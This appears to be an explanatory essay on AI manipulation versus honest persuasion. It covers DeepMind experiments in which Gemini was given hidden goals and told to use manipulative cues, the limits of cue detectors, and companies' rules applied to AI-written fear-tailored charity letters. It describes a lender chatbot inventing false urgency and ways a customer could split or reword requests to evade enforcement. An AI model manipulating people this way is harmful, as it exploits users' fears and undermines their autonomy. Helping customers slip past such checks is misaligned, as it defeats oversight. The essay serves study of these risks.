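El-Sayed and colleagues separated harm caused by the process from harm caused by the outcome. They regard manipulation as wrong in itself because it fails to respect the person's autonomy. Honest persuasion can still have a harmful outcome. Their example is someone who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

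| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion** | A chatbot explains the evidence on smoking, and the user quits | The nutritious meal contains something the child is allergic to |
| **Manipulation** | A chatbot shames the user into quitting | A chatbot convinces the user that they have no friends, and they harm themselves |

Better information could prevent the harm in the top right box, but it would not remove the wrong in the bottom left box, where the outcome is already good. The EU's AI Act mainly covers the bottom right box, since its ban requires significant harm.

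El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between the two kinds of persuasion is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session. The heart charity's letters could also fit both definitions. They contain relevant facts, but the charity may have picked them because frightened readers will not weigh them calmly.

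The paper covers both what a model tells its own user and what it writes for one person to send to another. But of its three reasons for thinking that AI creates new risks, two apply mainly to conversations, where a chatbot can adjust to each reply and influence someone in small steps over a long time. The third reason is that nobody reviews most of what these systems write, which applies equally to 10,000 letters written by a model.

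### The DeepMind experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned this distinction into a test. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each country, they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

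Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy study they rated a proposal, in the finance study they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health study they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The second group's model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. The third group read one-sided cards instead of chatting with a model.

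Afterwards, everyone gave their view again. The researchers recorded whether people had become surer of a view they already leaned towards or had moved to the other side of the scale. They also gave people the chance to make a commitment without payment, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see a financial adviser, and to spend money, such as by giving up part of a bonus for a donation or a trial of the supplement. The petitions, charities and products were fictitious, and participants learned this at the end.

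| Subject | Effect on beliefs | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models changed more minds than the cards, with no significant difference between the models | Both models got more people to agree to sign a petition, but not to donate |
| Finance | Both models beat the cards; the one told to manipulate did better at strengthening existing views | Both models got more people to stake part of a bonus on their investment plan |
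| Health | The model told to manipulate reversed the most views; the other strengthened fewer views than the cards did | No significant difference |

The third group only read cards, so its results can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of having a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had already found that honest-looking conversations full of facts persuade better than short texts. The comparison between the two models is more informative, and it mostly showed no significant difference. The cards may also have been unusually convincing in the health study, which presented them as reviews from other people.

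The researchers measured the process separately by counting eight kinds of manipulative cue: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other people, making people doubt their surroundings, and making people doubt their own perception. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% from the other model. However, the two models did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded about policy.

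Particular cues also had no consistent relationship with influence. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour, while those that maligned others or cast doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to change beliefs. These are correlations; the model might, for example, have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

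Counts of manipulative cues therefore did not reliably predict influence. A company that counted only cues could overlook a model that persuades people by other means. El-Sayed and colleagues would also object to a model that constantly tries to frighten people and fails, which a company could overlook if it measured only whether people changed their minds.

The experiments also lend some support to the researcher who told Fortune that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. DeepMind showed that a company can do it, but the work required thousands of people, and the results for one topic did not predict those for another. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Western country, 22 showed a significant difference. The study did not test letters, because the model always tried to persuade people directly and never wrote messages for someone else to send.

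### What a detector can read

Akbulut and colleagues could not have people read every reply, so they used a language model to detect the eight cues. To check its output, they collected 5,401 labels from crowd-workers, plus others from experts and their own team, on 499 replies from 271 conversations. These conversations were all about public policy, so they did not use the model on the finance and health conversations, where they had not validated it.

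A detector of this kind works best when the technique is visible in the wording. For example, telling someone that only a fool would disagree puts pressure on them in any context. Some other cues depend on facts outside the text. The lender's chatbot told the woman behind with her rent that its offer ended at midnight, which was false urgency only because the deadline was invented. To recognize this, a detector would need the lender's actual terms as well as the transcript.

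A detector that looks for appeals to fear can raise false alarms. A free debt adviser might also tell the woman that tenants in arrears can lose their homes, because she would need to know it. A detector that flags every mention of eviction will flag the adviser along with the lender, but one that ignores true statements about eviction will miss the second version of the lender's pitch, which contained no lies.

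Selection is the fault a detector is least able to find, and it is no easier to see in a single fundraising letter than in the article about ARD. The letter to the 51-year-old man might describe research into inherited heart disease calmly and accurately, with no cue for the detector to count. A reader could see the tailoring by comparing the letter with the other 9,999 or by looking at the charity's request.

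An AI company may therefore do better to examine the job a customer gives the model than the letters the model writes. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest several ways to build classifiers for manipulative text, and a company could run such a classifier on the customer's instructions as well as the output. A request to "find what each donor is most afraid of and open with it" is much easier to classify than any of the resulting letters.

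### Ten thousand fundraising letters

The companies' rules give a surprisingly uncertain answer to the heart charity's request.

| Rule | Does it forbid the letters? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI on campaigning | No, because a heart charity's appeal isn't about a candidate, party or ballot measure |
| All three companies on spam | Probably not if the donors agreed to receive appeals; otherwise unclear |
| OpenAI on classifying people by personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes | Probably, if the model works out the fears or sorts donors by them |
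| OpenAI on manipulation and vulnerabilities | Only if using a known fear counts as manipulating or exploiting the reader |
| Anthropic on hidden sponsors and fake personas | No, because the charity signs its letters |
| Anthropic on private information such as health data | Yes, if the charity uses the information without permission |
| Anthropic on manipulative products and services | Unclear, because a mailing may not count as either and the fear may not impair anyone's decision |
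| Google on deception | No |

The clearest obstacles are about privacy, and the charity might overcome them without changing the letters by asking donors for permission to use their information. The rules that address the fear itself all depend on what counts as manipulation.

The answer is simpler if the charity is campaigning for a ballot measure to fund heart clinics. OpenAI would forbid the letters because they would be individualized campaign messages. Anthropic's clause on mass messages to voters would allow the letters if they disclosed that an AI wrote them, although its clause on manipulative techniques might still apply. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge how frightening a letter is. But it also stops a campaign from sending 10,000 people a fair explanation of the measure, tailored to what each person asked about.

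There is a good case for refusing to write the charity's letters. The charity chose each fear because it expected that fear to bring in money, and the readers can't know this. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 donors would give $30 after a plain letter and 500 would after a tailored one. The tailored letters would raise $15,000 instead of $9,000, but the other 9,500 people would have opened a letter about something that frightens them and given nothing. The charity's accounts would include the extra money but not the distress. If the method is manipulative, it is still harmful even when the extra $6,000 goes to research.

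People who would allow the letters can reply that good fundraisers already do this. The man whose father died at 52 may have become a donor for that reason, and news about inherited heart disease is probably what he most wants from the charity. It might lead him to get a check-up. A heart charity could hardly write to anyone if it had to avoid subjects its donors fear. Refusal would also favour large charities, which can pay people to write such letters by hand.

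The stakes are also modest, since a donor who gives $30 loses far less than a borrower who takes a ruinous loan. And if appeals to fear work as poorly in letters as they seemed to in DeepMind's policy conversations, the letters may not put much pressure on anyone. But that would also weaken the charity's case for using fear, because it would lose little by leaving it out.

It seems best to allow the letters on certain conditions. The first is that the charity uses only what donors chose to tell it. The man may have mentioned his father on a donation form. But if the model inferred the widow's fear from her age, her address and a remark to a volunteer, she never agreed to let the charity use it.

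The second condition is that the fear must relate to the charity's work. Research into inherited heart disease is directly relevant to the man's risk. The widow is afraid of lying undiscovered, and a donation to heart research would not make that any less likely.

The third condition is that the charity tells each reader why they got their version of the letter. The man's letter could begin, "You told us about your father, so we thought you would want to hear about this research." He would probably accept that, and might be touched. The widow's would have to begin, "We know you are afraid of dying alone, so here is the story of a woman who did." No charity would be willing to include that explanation, which is a good reason not to send her the letter at all.

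Someone at the charity should also read a random sample of the letters before they go out. If 1% of the letters are unacceptable, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. OpenAI forbids individualized messages in political campaigns even if a person checks every one, but a check of this size seems proportionate for a charity's appeal to people who have agreed to hear from it.

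An AI company can enforce such conditions only when it recognises that a request falls under them. The charity could call the fears "interests", or ask for the letters one at a time, so that each request looked like ordinary correspondence. The company would then have to look for patterns across all the account's requests, much as social networks do to find fake profiles. The charity could also avoid the conditions by running an openly available model on its own computers, where no AI company would see the instructions.
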